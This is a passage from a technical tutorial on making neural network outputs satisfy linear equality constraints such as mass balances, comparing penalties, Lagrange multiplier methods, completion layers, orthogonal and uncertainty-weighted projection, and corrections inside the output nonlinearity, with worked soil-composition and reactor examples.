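1. Train with λ and ρ fixed until the loss on held-out data stops falling.
2. Add ρ times the remaining residual to λ.
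3. If the residual has not shrunk by a chosen factor since the previous round, increase ρ.
4. Train again with the new values.

At the end of step 1, the gradient of f plus (λ + ρr) times the gradient of r is zero. The ordinary Lagrangian would be stationary at the same point if its multiplier were λ + ρr, so step 2 updates λ to that value.

For the soil sample with ρ = 10, each round divides the residual by 31, reducing it to 0.0071, then 0.00023, then 0.000007. After three rounds, the residual is about a tenth of what a pure penalty leaves at ρ = 1000, and the condition number is still 31.

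The squared term also fixes the one-weight problem. It adds 2.25ρ to the second derivative of −0.31 at the solution, which makes the solution a local minimum for any ρ above about 0.14. With ρ = 3 and λ starting at zero, the method converges quickly to the true weight, ln 2 ≈ 0.693:

| Round | λ | w | exp(w) + exp(−w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.417 | 2.176 |
| 2 | −0.972 | 0.704 | 2.517 |
| 3 | −0.922 | 0.693 | 2.499 |

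The first round uses only a penalty and misses the required 2.5 by a wide margin. A penalty alone would need a weight of about 1,200 to match the third round. The augmented Lagrangian also removes the duality gap of 0.48, because with the right multiplier its minimum equals the minimum of the constrained problem.

*AL-CoLe* (Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro, 2025) proves that the augmented Lagrangian has no duality gap for a broad class of constrained learning problems, including nonconvex ones. The main condition is that the set of weights with near-optimal loss and nearly satisfied constraints is closed and bounded. An ordinary ReLU network fails this condition because multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights by 1,000 and dividing its outgoing weights by 1,000 leaves the output unchanged, so the set is unbounded. Capping the weights or adding weight decay to the objective would satisfy the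 condition.

A zero duality gap doesn't ensure that a finite multiplier achieves the optimum. To guarantee that, they also assume that the functions are twice differentiable, which excludes ReLUs, and that the gradients of the active constraints are linearly independent at the solution. Independence is plausible for a few constraints on averages, but much less so for thousands of similar conditions on the same weights.

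One experiment used the augmented Lagrangian to train networks to predict criminal reoffending, with limits on how much the predictions could depend on gender and race on average. The multipliers changed more smoothly than with the ordinary Lagrangian, and the final network was better. Flipping a person's recorded gender changed 1.5% of its predictions, down from 7.6%. Picking at random among the networks from different stages of ordinary Lagrangian training gave similar results, but requires storing them all.

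### One multiplier for the average, or one per example

Suppose there are now two samples instead of one, with measured shares that sum to 1.22 and 0.90. The simplest extension uses one multiplier for the average residual, which is 0.06. This shared multiplier lowers both sums by the same amount until their average is 1, at λ = 0.02. The average constraint then holds exactly, but the sums are 1.16 and 0.84, so both samples violate the balance, and the second is further off than before.

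Separate multipliers of 0.073 and −0.033 would correct both samples. For N training examples and m constraints, this takes mN multipliers. *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning* (Chamon and Ribeiro, 2020) sets up training this way for constraints that must hold at individual points. Each example's multiplier changes according to that example's violation.

However, these multipliers don't carry over to new inputs. Each one weights the violation at a single training example, and after training it remains only in its effect on W and c, which all inputs share. A new soil sample has its own h and would need its own multiplier, but the output layer has no term for one. Networks with other nonlinearities can also solve for a new multiplier at every input, as softmax does, but this changes how they compute their outputs.

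Training a second network to predict the multiplier wouldn't satisfy the constraint exactly either. In the soil example, where each unit of λ changes the sum by 3, an error of 0.001 in the predicted multiplier would leave a residual of 0.003.

### Solving for the multipliers directly

In their pose-estimation experiment, Márquez-Neila and colleagues did not adjust the multipliers by gradient updates. At each step they solved for the change in the weights and the multipliers together. If Δw is the change in the weights, s the learning rate, g the gradient of the loss, C the vector of current violations and J the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the weights, the equations are

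Δw/s + JᵀΛ = −g and JΔw = −C.

Without constraints, the left equation is an ordinary gradient step. The right equation requires the linearised constraints to hold after the step, and the multipliers Λ correct the step so that they do. The two equations together are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the standard optimality conditions for constrained problems, applied to the linearised step.

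With millions of weights, the matrix of this system is too large to store. Márquez-Neila and colleagues therefore used a Krylov method, which solves a linear system using only products of its matrix with vectors. Backpropagation can compute these products without forming the matrix. They chose a variant called MINRES-QLP because it can handle nearly singular systems like theirs.

This made the calculation possible, but it was still slow. Training with soft penalties took 0.8 to 1.6 seconds per iteration, while training with hard constraints took 3 to 32 seconds with plain stochastic gradient descent and 103 seconds with a modified version of Adam. Soft penalties with ordinary Adam gave the best results, closely followed by hard constraints with plain gradient descent. Adam also stayed stable at large penalty weights, which made the weight fairly easy to choose and removed one of the main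 reasons for using hard constraints.

The hard-constraint updates undid progress made on earlier batches. In the test with 200 spheres, they also sometimes worsened the constraints they were meant to satisfy on the current batch.

Newer methods have made the computational part of this result outdated. Ramirez and colleagues found that simple multiplier updates increased training time by about 5% in a small classification task (from 5.40 to 5.68 seconds) and by about 2% in a task that limited the number of nonzero weights (from 8.17 to 8.30 minutes). These runs had a single constraint on an average or on the network as a whole, so they don't show that almost 780,000 separate conditions would add as little time. More importantly, constraint layers now satisfy linear equalities by construction, so there is no need to force the shared weights to do it. The 2017 result is still a reason for caution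 with nonlinear constraints that have no such layer.

### Why the duality gap can be small

Multiplier methods can work for networks even if the permitted weights form a curved surface. Luiz Chamon, Alejandro Ribeiro and their colleagues have developed the main explanation, in which they analyze functions instead of weights.

If two functions have outputs z that satisfy Az = b for every input, the average of their outputs (not their pre-activations) does too. So if training could choose any function, minimizing a convex loss under this constraint would be a convex problem, which has no duality gap under the usual conditions. A network can't represent every function, and representing the average of two networks generally requires a wider one. But if the available networks can closely approximate all such averages, the duality gap should be small.

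Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2020), in *The Empirical Duality Gap of Constrained Statistical Learning*, made this precise for convex losses. Their bound compares the best value over all functions with what a finite network can reach through its dual problem on a finite sample. A later paper, Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses*, bounds the duality gap of the network's own problem by

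(1 + ‖μ‖₁)Mν.

Here ν measures how closely the networks approximate averages of networks, M bounds how fast the losses change with the outputs, and ‖μ‖₁ is the sum of the optimal multipliers of a related problem over functions. For example, if M = 1, ν = 0.01 and ‖μ‖₁ = 5, the gap is at most 0.06. A richer network makes ν smaller but requires more data for its average loss on the training sample to reliably match the average over all inputs.

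The result for nonconvex losses uses a different kind of mixing. Suppose one soil model always predicts shares that sum to 1.1 and another always predicts shares that sum to 0.9. Using each model on half of the inputs gives an average sum of 1, and any other loss is also the average of the two models' losses, whether or not it is convex. This requires that no single input has positive probability. The function space must also be decomposable, meaning that two functions can be joined along any boundary.

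This argument works only for constraints on averages. In the example, the mixed model satisfies the average constraint exactly but violates the balance at every input. The zero duality gap for nonconvex losses therefore does not apply to a mass balance that each prediction must satisfy.

*Strong Duality Relations in Nonconvex Risk-Constrained Learning* (Kalogerias and Pougkakiotis, 2023) weakens the assumptions of the 2021 result, which treated classification and regression separately and required the function space to be convex, closed and decomposable. The 2023 paper handles both cases together, requires only that the function space be decomposable, and fixes some technical problems in the earlier proof. It also extends the result from averages to other summaries of the loss, such as the average over the worst 5% of cases. It still requires that some function satisfy the constraints with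 strict inequality.

Equalities can't meet that last requirement, because an equality is a pair of opposite inequalities and no function can satisfy both with a margin. One workaround is to replace the equality with a tolerance, for example by requiring the average absolute residual to be at most 0.001. In the theory of Chamon and colleagues, the multipliers are then at most the largest possible loss divided by the available margin. That margin can't exceed the tolerance, so if losses can reach 1, this general bound is at least 1,000, and keeping the guaranteed gap below 0.01 would require ν to be about 0.00001. The actual multipliers may be far smaller, but the guarantee becomes weaker as the tolerance tightens.

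A small gap also doesn't guarantee that the last network satisfies the constraints. Chamon and colleagues prove that their algorithm estimates the optimal value well, but note that its final weights may be neither optimal nor feasible. Their feasibility guarantee applies to a network picked at random from all training rounds, and again covers only averages. In their experiment on making an image classifier robust to small distortions, the final networks did well. The multiplier rose above 200 early in training and ended between 0 and 0.5, which no fixed weight could reproduce. Training took two to five times as many passes through the data as standard training on distorted images.

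### Constraints at almost every input

Guarantees also exist for constraints on individual inputs, but they are weaker than a hard constraint. Chamon and Ribeiro prove that a network trained with one multiplier per example can satisfy its constraints on a set of inputs with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε shrinks as the training sample grows. They assume convex losses and a network class that closely approximates the relevant functions at every input, whereas constraints on averages require a close approximation only on average.

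In their income-prediction experiment, reversing the recorded gender changed about 8% of an unconstrained network's test predictions. The constrained network was insensitive to gender on more than 99% of the test set. That is a large improvement for fairness, but a 1% failure rate can matter for physical balances. If each of ten linked plant units independently missed its tolerance on 1% of inputs, at least one would miss it about 10% of the time.

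*Everywhere Learning* (Boero, Hounie et al., 2026) shows why the remaining inputs are hard to deal with. In one example, the task is to find the number θ closest to 1 that is no larger than any possible value of x, where x lies between 0 and 1. If x can come arbitrarily close to 0, the answer is θ = 0. Someone who has only a sample of x would choose the smallest value in it. With a thousand values spread evenly, the smallest is typically about 0.001, so the error is small. But if small values are very rare, for example if the probability of a value below x is exp(1 − 1/x), the smallest of a thousand is typically about 0.13, and even a million values only lower it to about 0.07.

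The ideal multiplier at an input equals the sensitivity of the optimum to the constraint there, divided by the probability of seeing that input. The multiplier can therefore be very large, or even unbounded, at a rare input where the optimum is highly sensitive to the constraint. In that case, no general learning rate holds for all distributions, even if every average converges at the usual rate.

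One remedy is to cap the multipliers. This is mathematically equivalent to allowing violations with a fixed penalty per unit, which tends to concentrate them on a few inputs. The method was tested on predicting whether teams of AI agents would solve coding tasks from two benchmarks, one of which made up only a small part of the training data. Compared with ordinary training, it improved accuracy on the rarer benchmark by 10.0% and reduced it on the other by 0.7%. That is a good trade for a classifier, but in a mass balance the cap allows the violations that the constraint was supposed to rule out.

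All these guarantees also assume that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. They do not cover a plant running at an unusual feed rate, even though the plant still conserves mass.

### Constraints or penalties

Ramirez and colleagues argue that a fixed weighted sum of the loss and the constraint is the wrong default when the constraint must hold. One of their examples is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε, where ε is a limit between 0 and 1. The solution has sin x = ε. But cos x + c sin x is concave on this interval for every weight c ≥ 0, so its minimum is always at an end, even when c is the correct Lagrange multiplier. Weights below 1 give x = π/2, which violates the constraint, and weights above 1 give x = 0, which satisfies it with far more slack than needed.

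Simple multiplier updates don't converge on this problem either. Ramirez and colleagues damped them by making the force on the constraint depend on the current violation r as well as the accumulated violation. This is equivalent to the augmented Lagrangian, in which the force is λ + ρr. With this change, they found the right solution at every limit they tested.

They also argue that penalty weights are harder to tune. In a classification task where the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%, none of 20 penalty weights brought the average within a percentage point of the target. When the same 20 values were used as step sizes for the multiplier, 15 of them did. Accuracy was 84% with the multiplier, against 74% for the penalty weight that came closest to the target. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable weight.

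Their other objection concerns accountability, since lowering a penalty weight can pass for routine tuning, whereas loosening a stated tolerance visibly changes the problem. This seems right for quadratic penalties too. In the soil example, a weight of ρ = 10 leaves a residual of 0.0071 for a sample that starts 0.22 too high, but the residual differs for every other sample, so a user can't tell from ρ what error to expect.

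The rest of the argument applies less directly to linear equalities. It concerns penalties that are a fixed multiple of the constraint function itself, and Ramirez and colleagues explicitly exempt classical penalties on violations. With a fixed multiple of a·z − b, training would lower every sum by the same amount, including those already too small, so people normally square the residual. Squaring also helps in the trigonometric example, where a quadratic penalty with ρ = 100 gives sin x ≈ 0.506 for the constraint sin x = 0.5. Quadratic penalties can therefore have a workable weight, but they still have the bias and poor conditioning described above.

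*Robust Calibration of Large Vision-Language Adapters* (2024) chose a penalty over Lagrange multipliers to keep a classifier's scores within a set range, arguing that multipliers are prone to instability and non-convergence in deep learning. But *Achieving Constraints in Neural Networks* (2023) attributes the same problems to both quadratic penalties and multipliers, and recommends the augmented Lagrangian to remedy them. These problems are a reason to damp the updates, but they don't settle the choice in favour of penalties.

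Ramirez and colleagues accept several objections. Penalties suit preferences that have no natural threshold, and they are often good enough in practice. Multiplier methods can oscillate, particularly when small batches give noisy estimates of the violation, and damping the oscillations adds settings to tune. A constraint that holds on the training data may also fail on new data. They reply that penalties generalise no better. This is true, but the problem remains for anyone who needs every prediction to satisfy the constraint.

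For that case, they recommend neither method. When the permitted outputs have a structure that a method can exploit, they advise enforcing the constraint directly, for example with a constrained output layer. The solutions of Az = b have about the simplest such structure. Multipliers that act only during training make more sense for requirements on averages, or for constraints too complicated to build into a layer.

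## Solving for some outputs and projecting onto the constraint

A constraint layer is a final computation, usually without trainable weights, that maps any raw output to one satisfying Az = b. When the outputs can take any real value, this mapping requires only a few matrix operations. Either the network predicts some outputs and the layer computes the rest, or the network predicts all of them and the layer corrects them.

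### Computing some outputs from the others

In the reactor example, the constraints on the three outgoing flows are z₁ + z₂ = 10 and z₂ − z₃ = 2. A network could predict only the ethylbenzene flow z₁, and the layer would compute z₂ = 10 − z₁ and z₃ = z₂ − 2. Any prediction then satisfies both balances. This method is called completion, and *DC3* (2021) uses it for the equality constraints in a network that approximately solves optimisation problems.

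With n outputs and m independent constraints, the network predicts n − m outputs, collected in a vector p, and the layer computes the remaining m, collected in q. If B and C are the corresponding columns of A, the constraint is Bp + Cq = b, so

q = C⁻¹(b − Bp).

C must be invertible, so the layer can't compute just any set of outputs from the rest. In the distillation model of Chen and colleagues, one constraint fixes the total of three flows leaving the first column, and another does the same for the second. The layer can therefore compute one flow from each column, but not two from the same column.

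Completion is one case of a more general form,

z = z₀ + Nt,

where z₀ is any solution of Az = b and the columns of N span the null space of A, the directions in which z can move without changing Az. The network predicts the n − m numbers in t. The linear output layer described earlier for the reactor had this form, with z₀ = (0, 10, 8) and (1, −1, −1) as the only column of N. In completion, t is simply p.

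Another choice of N can make training better conditioned. When n shares must sum to 1, the squared error under completion has a condition number of n with respect to the predicted shares. Using perpendicular, unit-length columns for N reduces this to 1. The difference hardly matters for three soil shares, but with 200 shares, completion could slow plain gradient descent.

*Linearly Constrained Neural Networks* (2020) applies the same idea to vector fields by modelling the field as a linear transformation of an underlying potential. For example, the velocity of an incompressible fluid in two dimensions must have zero divergence. The field (∂ψ/∂y, −∂ψ/∂x) has zero divergence for any smooth function ψ, so the network only has to learn ψ. Learning ψ is also a smaller problem, so less data and a smaller network can be enough.

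### Errors in the computed outputs

Completion requires choosing which outputs to compute from the others. With the soil network's raw shares of 0.02 sand, 0.90 silt and 0.30 clay, computing clay from the other two gives 0.08, computing silt gives 0.68, and computing sand gives −0.20. A network trained with completion would make different predictions, but if the targets satisfy the constraint, the computed share's error would still be minus the sum of the other shares' errors. If those errors are independent and similar in size, the computed share's error is typically about 1.4 times as large as each of them when there are two other shares, and 5.4 times as large when there are 29.

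The coefficients can make this worse. If z₁ + 0.01z₂ = 5, computing z₂ from z₁ multiplies the error in z₁ by 100, while computing z₁ from z₂ divides the error in z₂ by 100. So it is usually better to solve for an output with a large coefficient.

Completion also doesn't keep the computed outputs in range. The predicted outputs can pass through an exponential or sigmoid, but the constraint alone determines the computed ones. In the reactor, an exponential would keep z₁ positive, but a prediction of z₁ = 9 still gives z₃ = −1.

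For linear constraints on unbounded outputs, completion excludes only outputs that violate the constraint, because every z that satisfies Az = b corresponds to exactly one p. Marsh, Chachuat and del Rio Chanona (2026) object in *Embedding Linear Equality Constraints in Probabilistic Neural Networks for Dynamic Modelling* that completion may make the model less expressive, but that objection does not apply in this case. They are right that completion may spread prediction errors to the full output.

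### Completion in a climate model

Climate models are too coarse to resolve individual clouds, so they approximate the effects of clouds and convection within each grid cell. *Enforcing Analytic Constraints in Neural Networks Emulating Physical Systems* (Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues, 2021) trained neural networks to do this for a simulated ocean-covered planet. From 304 values describing a column of air, the networks predict how quickly convection heats and moistens the air at each of 30 levels, along with rainfall and radiation. They were trained on 42 million samples from one simulated year and tested on another 42 million from the next.

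Energy, water, longwave radiation and shortwave radiation must all balance in each column. The network predicts 214 outputs, and four fixed layers compute four more, one after another:

1. The net shortwave radiation at the surface is the net amount entering at the top minus what the air absorbs.
2. The net longwave radiation at the surface follows from a similar balance.
3. The change in humidity at the lowest level makes the column's water balance.
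4. The heating at the lowest level makes its energy balance.

The energy balance comes last because it uses the other three results. The loss covers all the outputs, so training accounts for errors in the computed ones.

Beucler and colleagues compared this network with an unconstrained one and with one trained using a penalty. The errors and residuals below are in squared watts per square metre:

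| Method | Mean squared error | Mean squared residual |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 149 | 90 |
| Penalty, 1% of the loss weight | 151 | 38 |
| Completion | 152 | 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

A mean squared residual of 90 corresponds to a typical imbalance of about 9.5 watts per square metre. Imbalances of opposite sign may partly cancel over time, but Beucler and colleagues warn that the spurious energy in a long projection could exceed the projected radiative forcing from greenhouse gases. Completion removed the imbalance but increased the squared error by 2%. Even with 99% of the loss weight, the penalty left a squared residual of 3 and raised the squared error to about 380.

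As expected, errors were concentrated in the computed outputs. Beucler and colleagues trained five versions that computed the humidity and heating changes at different levels. Each had unusually large errors at the levels it computed, although the total error barely changed. Those levels are not physically special, so the pattern is an artefact of the method. Giving the computed outputs more weight in the loss reduced the artefact. They recommend a moderate factor such as 2, because the total error rises with the weight, reaching about 240 at a factor of 20.

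The constrained network was the most accurate for the combined heating and moistening term in the energy balance, but not for that term's individual components. This makes sense because the constraint rules out errors that change the total but allows large errors that cancel. The constraint also didn't improve predictions of rainfall, which is hard to predict from the state of the column. Beucler and colleagues caution that conserving energy does not guarantee good predictions far outside the training data, for example in the tropics of a warmer climate.

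They also tried a version with relative humidity in place of specific humidity, which makes the water and energy balances nonlinear. They converted the inputs to specific humidity, applied the same four layers, and converted the results back. The balances then held closely, but the squared error was about 1.5 times that of a network without conversions. Most of the increase came from the conversions, since an unconstrained network that used them had almost as large an error.

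### Orthogonal projection

In orthogonal projection, the network predicts all n outputs, and the layer replaces the raw output z with the closest point z′ that satisfies the constraint. This means minimising ½‖z′ − z‖² subject to Az′ = b. The Lagrangian is

½‖z′ − z‖² + λᵀ(Az′ − b).

Setting its derivative with respect to z′ to zero gives z′ = z − Aᵀλ. The constraint then requires Az − AAᵀλ = b, so λ = (AAᵀ)⁻¹(Az − b), and

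z′ = z − Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹(Az − b).

The KKT conditions for this problem are that the derivative is zero and the constraint holds. Because the problem is convex, the solution to these conditions is the minimum. The matrix AAᵀ is invertible as long as no constraint is redundant.

For the soil shares (0.02, 0.90, 0.30), λ is about 0.073. The multiplier updates in the previous section approached this value gradually, whereas here the layer computes λ directly for each input. Subtracting λ from each share gives about (−0.053, 0.827, 0.227), which sums to 1.

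The reactor example shows how two constraints interact. If the raw flows are (6.3, 4.0, 2.3), the first balance is 0.3 too high and the second is 0.3 too low, which gives λ = (0.3, −0.3). The two corrections to z₂ cancel, and the projected flows are (6, 4, 2).

If A is the same for every input, the software can compute the matrices once and store them as a fixed linear layer. If b is also fixed and the raw outputs come from a linear output layer, projection and completion can represent exactly the same functions. Projection doesn't require choosing which outputs to solve for, but its result depends on the units. For example, switching one flow to grams while the others stay in kilograms changes which point is closest.

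### Why projection cannot increase the squared error

Suppose the target y satisfies the constraint. The projection moves the output by z − z′ = Aᵀλ, and the remaining error satisfies A(z′ − y) = b − b = 0. The movement and the remaining error are therefore perpendicular:

(Aᵀλ)·(z′ − y) = λ·A(z′ − y) = 0.

They form the two shorter sides of a right triangle whose longest side is the original error, so by Pythagoras' theorem

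‖z − y‖² = ‖z − z′‖² + ‖z′ − y‖².

The squared error thus falls by exactly the squared distance that the projection moves the output, so it can never rise. If the true soil shares are (0.05, 0.80, 0.15), the error falls from 0.0334 to 0.0173, a difference of 0.22²/3, or about 0.0161.

Projecting onto m constraints removes a fraction m/n of the expected squared error if the errors in the n outputs are independent, with zero mean and equal variance. That is a third for the soil shares, but less than 2% for the climate model, which has four constraints on 218 outputs.

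The guarantee applies only to the total squared error, so the error in a single output can grow. In the soil example, the error in sand grows from 0.03 to about 0.10. Other measures of error can also increase. If two shares are exactly right and the third is 0.3 too high, projection lowers all three by 0.1, which leaves the third 0.2 too high and the other two 0.1 too low. The squared error falls from 0.09 to 0.06, but the total absolute error rises from 0.3 to 0.4.

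Noisy targets can also hide the improvement. If the measured shares sum to 1.22 and the network reproduces them perfectly, projection moves the output away from the measurements. But it still moves the output closer to the true shares, because those sum to 1.

Chen and colleagues warn that projecting only after training may reduce accuracy. For a fixed network, projection cannot increase the squared error if the targets satisfy the constraint and the projection uses the same units as the error. Training through the projection may still produce a better network, which a later section discusses.

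### Outputs outside their range

The projected sand share is −0.053, which is impossible because a 100-tonne load would contain minus 5.3 tonnes of sand. The sigmoid kept all three raw shares between 0 and 1, but the projection comes afterwards and does not enforce that range. The projected composition is still closer to the true one than the raw output was.

In the soil example, any share smaller than a third of the excess becomes negative, so small components fail first. Setting the sand share to zero doesn't help, because the shares then sum to 1.053. Projecting the pre-activations doesn't work either, because the constraint isn't linear in them. Satisfying both the sum and the range requires adjusting the values inside the nonlinearity or finding the closest point subject to bounds.

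### Projection in chemical process models

Chen and colleagues built the projection into a network they call KKT-hPINN and trained it on simulations of the ethylbenzene reactor, a plant that makes two ethers, and a pair of distillation columns. For the reactor, the ordinary network violated the balances by about 0.1. Adding a penalty reduced the violation to about 10⁻⁴ but made the prediction errors much larger. KKT-hPINN satisfied the balances to within rounding error, and its prediction error fell below the ordinary network's within 1,000 passes through the data. For the ether plant, the penalty left the violation at about 10⁻³, no better than the ordinary network.

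In *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints*, Iftakher, Golder and colleagues (2025) extended the method to nonlinear constraints and called it KKT-Hardnet. KKT-Hardnet uses the same closed-form projection when the constraints are linear in the outputs. They tested it on a distillation column that separates a refrigerant mixture, a problem with nine outputs and four linear constraints.

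One of these constraints sets the liquid returned to the column equal to the reflux ratio times the distillate flow. The reflux ratio is an input, so the constraint is linear in the outputs, but A changes from one input to the next. The layer can still use the formula, though it has to solve a system of four equations for each example.

The table compares root mean squared errors, multiplied by 1,000. The outputs differ between processes, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

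| Process | Outputs | Constraints | No constraint | Penalty | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ether plant (Chen and colleagues) | 5 | 1 | 1.04 | 4.20 | 0.77 |
| Distillation (Chen and colleagues) | 10 | 2 | 4.29 | 15.55 | 3.50 |
| Refrigerant column (Iftakher and colleagues) | 9 | 4 | 13.9 | 25.5 | 12.2 |

Projection had the lowest error in each case, 12% to 26% lower than with no constraint. In the ether plant, it also lowered the error on the two outputs that don't appear in the mass balance, from 1.09 to 0.84. The projection leaves those outputs unchanged, so the gain must have come from differences in training.

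The setup of these comparisons favours projection in two ways. The data came from simulators and satisfied the balances almost exactly, so the error guarantee applied. The penalties also seem poorly tuned, since a well-chosen weight should do better than the one used for the refrigerant column. There, the penalised network had an average constraint violation of 0.011, compared with 0.007 for the ordinary network, and its predictions were also worse.

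The advantage over an ordinary network depends less on tuning, but it varied. In the ether plant example, the ordinary network's error had a standard deviation of 0.26 over ten runs, about as large as the improvement. In the distillation example, the advantage almost disappeared when more of the roughly 5,000 samples were used for training.

Iftakher and colleagues also ran the refrigerant example with six constraints, some of them nonlinear, using an iterative projection. The mean squared error on held-out data rose from about 4 × 10⁻⁸ without constraints to 0.11 with them. They point out that a constrained network, unlike an unconstrained one, cannot fit data that violate the assumed physics. It isn't clear whether this or the harder optimisation caused the increase, but the good results for linear constraints don't automatically carry over to nonlinear ones.

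When b depends linearly on the input, the general formula printed by Iftakher and colleagues has the wrong sign on the matrix that multiplies the input. The sign should be minus, as Chen and colleagues have it.

*PL-KKT-hPINN* (Mohammadi, Budman and Pulsipher, 2026) divides the input space into regions and replaces a nonlinear constraint with a linear approximation in each. The outputs satisfy these approximations exactly, but they satisfy the original constraint only approximately.

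### Weighting the correction by uncertainty

Orthogonal projection subtracts 0.073 from every soil share, which is a small change for silt but more than the entire sand share. If the network usually predicts sand well and clay badly, most of the correction should go to clay. *A nudge to the truth* (2024) uses an uncertainty-weighted correction of this kind to conserve atoms in models of atmospheric composition.

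A probabilistic network can supply the weights. It predicts a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ instead of a single output. The layer then conditions this distribution on Az = b, as if the constraint were a new observation.

Before conditioning, Az has mean Aμ and covariance AΣAᵀ, and its covariance with z is ΣAᵀ. Let

K = ΣAᵀ(AΣAᵀ)⁻¹.

Then z − KAz is uncorrelated with Az, because ΣAᵀ − KAΣAᵀ = 0. For jointly Gaussian variables, this also makes them independent. Conditioning on Az = b therefore leaves z − KAz unchanged and replaces KAz with Kb. The new mean and covariance are

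μ′ = μ − K(Aμ − b) and Σ′ = Σ − KAΣ.

If the outputs are independent and have equal variance, the formula for the mean reduces to orthogonal projection. Otherwise it is a weighted projection, which minimises (μ′ − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(μ′ − μ) instead of the ordinary squared distance.

Suppose the soil network predicts independent shares with variances of 0.0004 for sand, 0.0020 for silt and 0.0064 for clay. Their sum has a variance of 0.0088, and the excess of 0.22 is divided among the shares in proportion to their variances. Subtracting the corrections of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.16 gives (0.01, 0.85, 0.14). With the same true shares as before, (0.05, 0.80, 0.15), the squared error is 0.0042, compared with 0.0173 for orthogonal projection.

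This improvement depends on realistic variances. If the network had swapped the variances for sand and clay, the result would be (−0.14, 0.85, 0.29), with a squared error of 0.058, which is worse than that of the uncorrected output. The argument from Pythagoras now applies only to an error weighted by Σ⁻¹, so the ordinary squared error can increase.

### What happens to the predicted variances

Conditioning also makes the predictions more certain. In the soil example, the standard deviations change as follows:

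| Share | Mean before | Mean after | Standard deviation before | Standard deviation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sand | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.0200 | 0.0195 |
| Silt | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.0447 | 0.0393 |
| Clay | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.0800 | 0.0418 |

Clay benefits most because the more certain predictions for sand and silt now help determine it. The sum has no variance left, so the remaining errors must sum to zero, and the errors in silt and clay now have a correlation of about −0.89.

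Conditioning can't increase any output's variance, and the reduction doesn't depend on the size of the residual. The standard deviations would fall by the same amounts if the raw shares had already summed to 1. But a residual many times larger than its predicted standard deviation suggests that the network is overconfident, and conditioning then makes it more so. In the example, the residual is about 2.3 standard deviations, which would be a warning if residuals that large occurred often.

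The exact constraint causes a technical problem during training. The usual Gaussian loss requires the inverse of Σ′, which doesn't exist when some combination of outputs has zero variance. Marsh and colleagues therefore add a small tolerance ε to the diagonal of AΣAᵀ before inverting it. For a single constraint with initial residual r₀, the remaining residual is

r = r₀ε / (s + ε),

where s is the predicted variance of Az. With s = 0.0088 and ε = 10⁻⁶, the soil residual falls from 0.22 to about 0.000025.

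If every output has variance 1, this is the formula for a quadratic penalty with weight 1/ε, except that the layer applies it to every prediction. So the constraint holds only to within a tolerance that depends on the network's confidence. If the network became so confident that s also fell to 10⁻⁶, half of the original residual would remain.

Marsh and colleagues tested the method on two simulated batch reactors, with 5% noise in the data. The constraints required certain combinations of concentrations to stay the same from one step to the next. With only one simulation for training, the constrained network had a mean squared error of 0.00036 in the first reactor, compared with 0.00094 for a network trained with a penalty and 0.0107 for one without constraints. In the second reactor, the corresponding errors were 0.0016, 0.0104 and 0.0140. With 100 simulations in the full dataset, the advantage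 disappeared, and in the second reactor the unconstrained network was slightly more accurate.

The reported violations are surprisingly large for a constraint layer, averaging between 0.015 and 0.047. On the largest dataset, they were no smaller than the unconstrained network's. This may be because b comes from the noisy measurement of the current state, so a prediction can match b closely and still miss the true conserved total.

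The constrained networks also trained in less than half the time on the larger datasets, probably because they could be smaller. Marsh and colleagues suggest that the constrained networks converge faster, but every network trained for the same 150 passes through the data, so faster convergence cannot explain the shorter times.

In a second paper, *Learning with Embedded Linear Equality Constraints via Variational Bayesian Inference*, Marsh, Chachuat and del Rio Chanona (2026) also learned the tolerance during training. Their battery model had eight outputs and two constraints, one on the components of the battery's voltage and one on its sources of heat. Conditioning reduced the average width of the prediction intervals from 0.067 to 0.059, with almost the same accuracy. The narrower intervals still contained 99% of the test values, the same as the wider ones.

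The learned tolerance was about 0.00001 for the voltage constraint and about 0.14 for the heat constraint. Marsh and colleagues attribute this difference to different amounts of measurement noise. But the logarithm of the heat tolerance had a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1 before training, and −1.99 and 1.00 afterwards. The data had almost no effect on these values, so the looser tolerance mostly reflects the initial assumption.

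To limit the number of parameters, this version also keeps only the variances from Σ′ and discards the correlations. The mean still satisfies the constraint up to the tolerance, but the predicted distribution no longer does. In the soil example, if the outputs were drawn independently with the standard deviations in the table, their sum would typically differ from 1 by about 0.06. Drawing samples that satisfy the constraint requires the full covariance matrix.

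Even the full covariance matrix doesn't keep the outputs in range, because a Gaussian distribution extends over all real numbers. After conditioning, sand has a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.0195, so the probability of a negative amount of sand is still about 30%.

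## Adjusting the values inside the output nonlinearity

Orthogonal projection gave the soil sample a negative amount of sand because it came after the sigmoid, where nothing keeps the shares between 0 and 1. Rangarajan and colleagues make the correction before the nonlinearity instead. They shift the pre-activations, so that the output becomes

z = σ(u + Aᵀλ),

and they solve for λ separately for each input so that Az = b. The corrected shares therefore stay in range. Because λ changes with the input, the shares can also vary from sample to sample and still sum to 1, which three sigmoid outputs with fixed weights cannot do in an ordinary ReLU or tanh network.

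### Solving for the shift

In the soil example, A = (1, 1, 1), so the layer adds the same number λ to all three pre-activations and has to solve

σ(−3.892 + λ) + σ(2.197 + λ) + σ(−0.847 + λ) = 1.

Newton's method divides the current residual by the rate at which it changes with λ, and subtracts the result from λ. For sigmoids, that rate is the sum of the slopes z(1 − z), which is 0.3196 at λ = 0. The first step is therefore −0.22/0.3196, or about −0.688. One more step almost removes the residual:

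| λ | Sand | Silt | Clay | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0200 | 0.9000 | 0.3000 | 0.2200 |
| −0.6884 | 0.0101 | 0.8189 | 0.1772 | 0.0062 |
| −0.7088 | 0.0099 | 0.8158 | 0.1742 | 0.000002 |

The solution is λ ≈ −0.709, with shares of about (0.010, 0.816, 0.174). The multiplier is negative because this method adds Aᵀλ, while orthogonal projection subtracts it.

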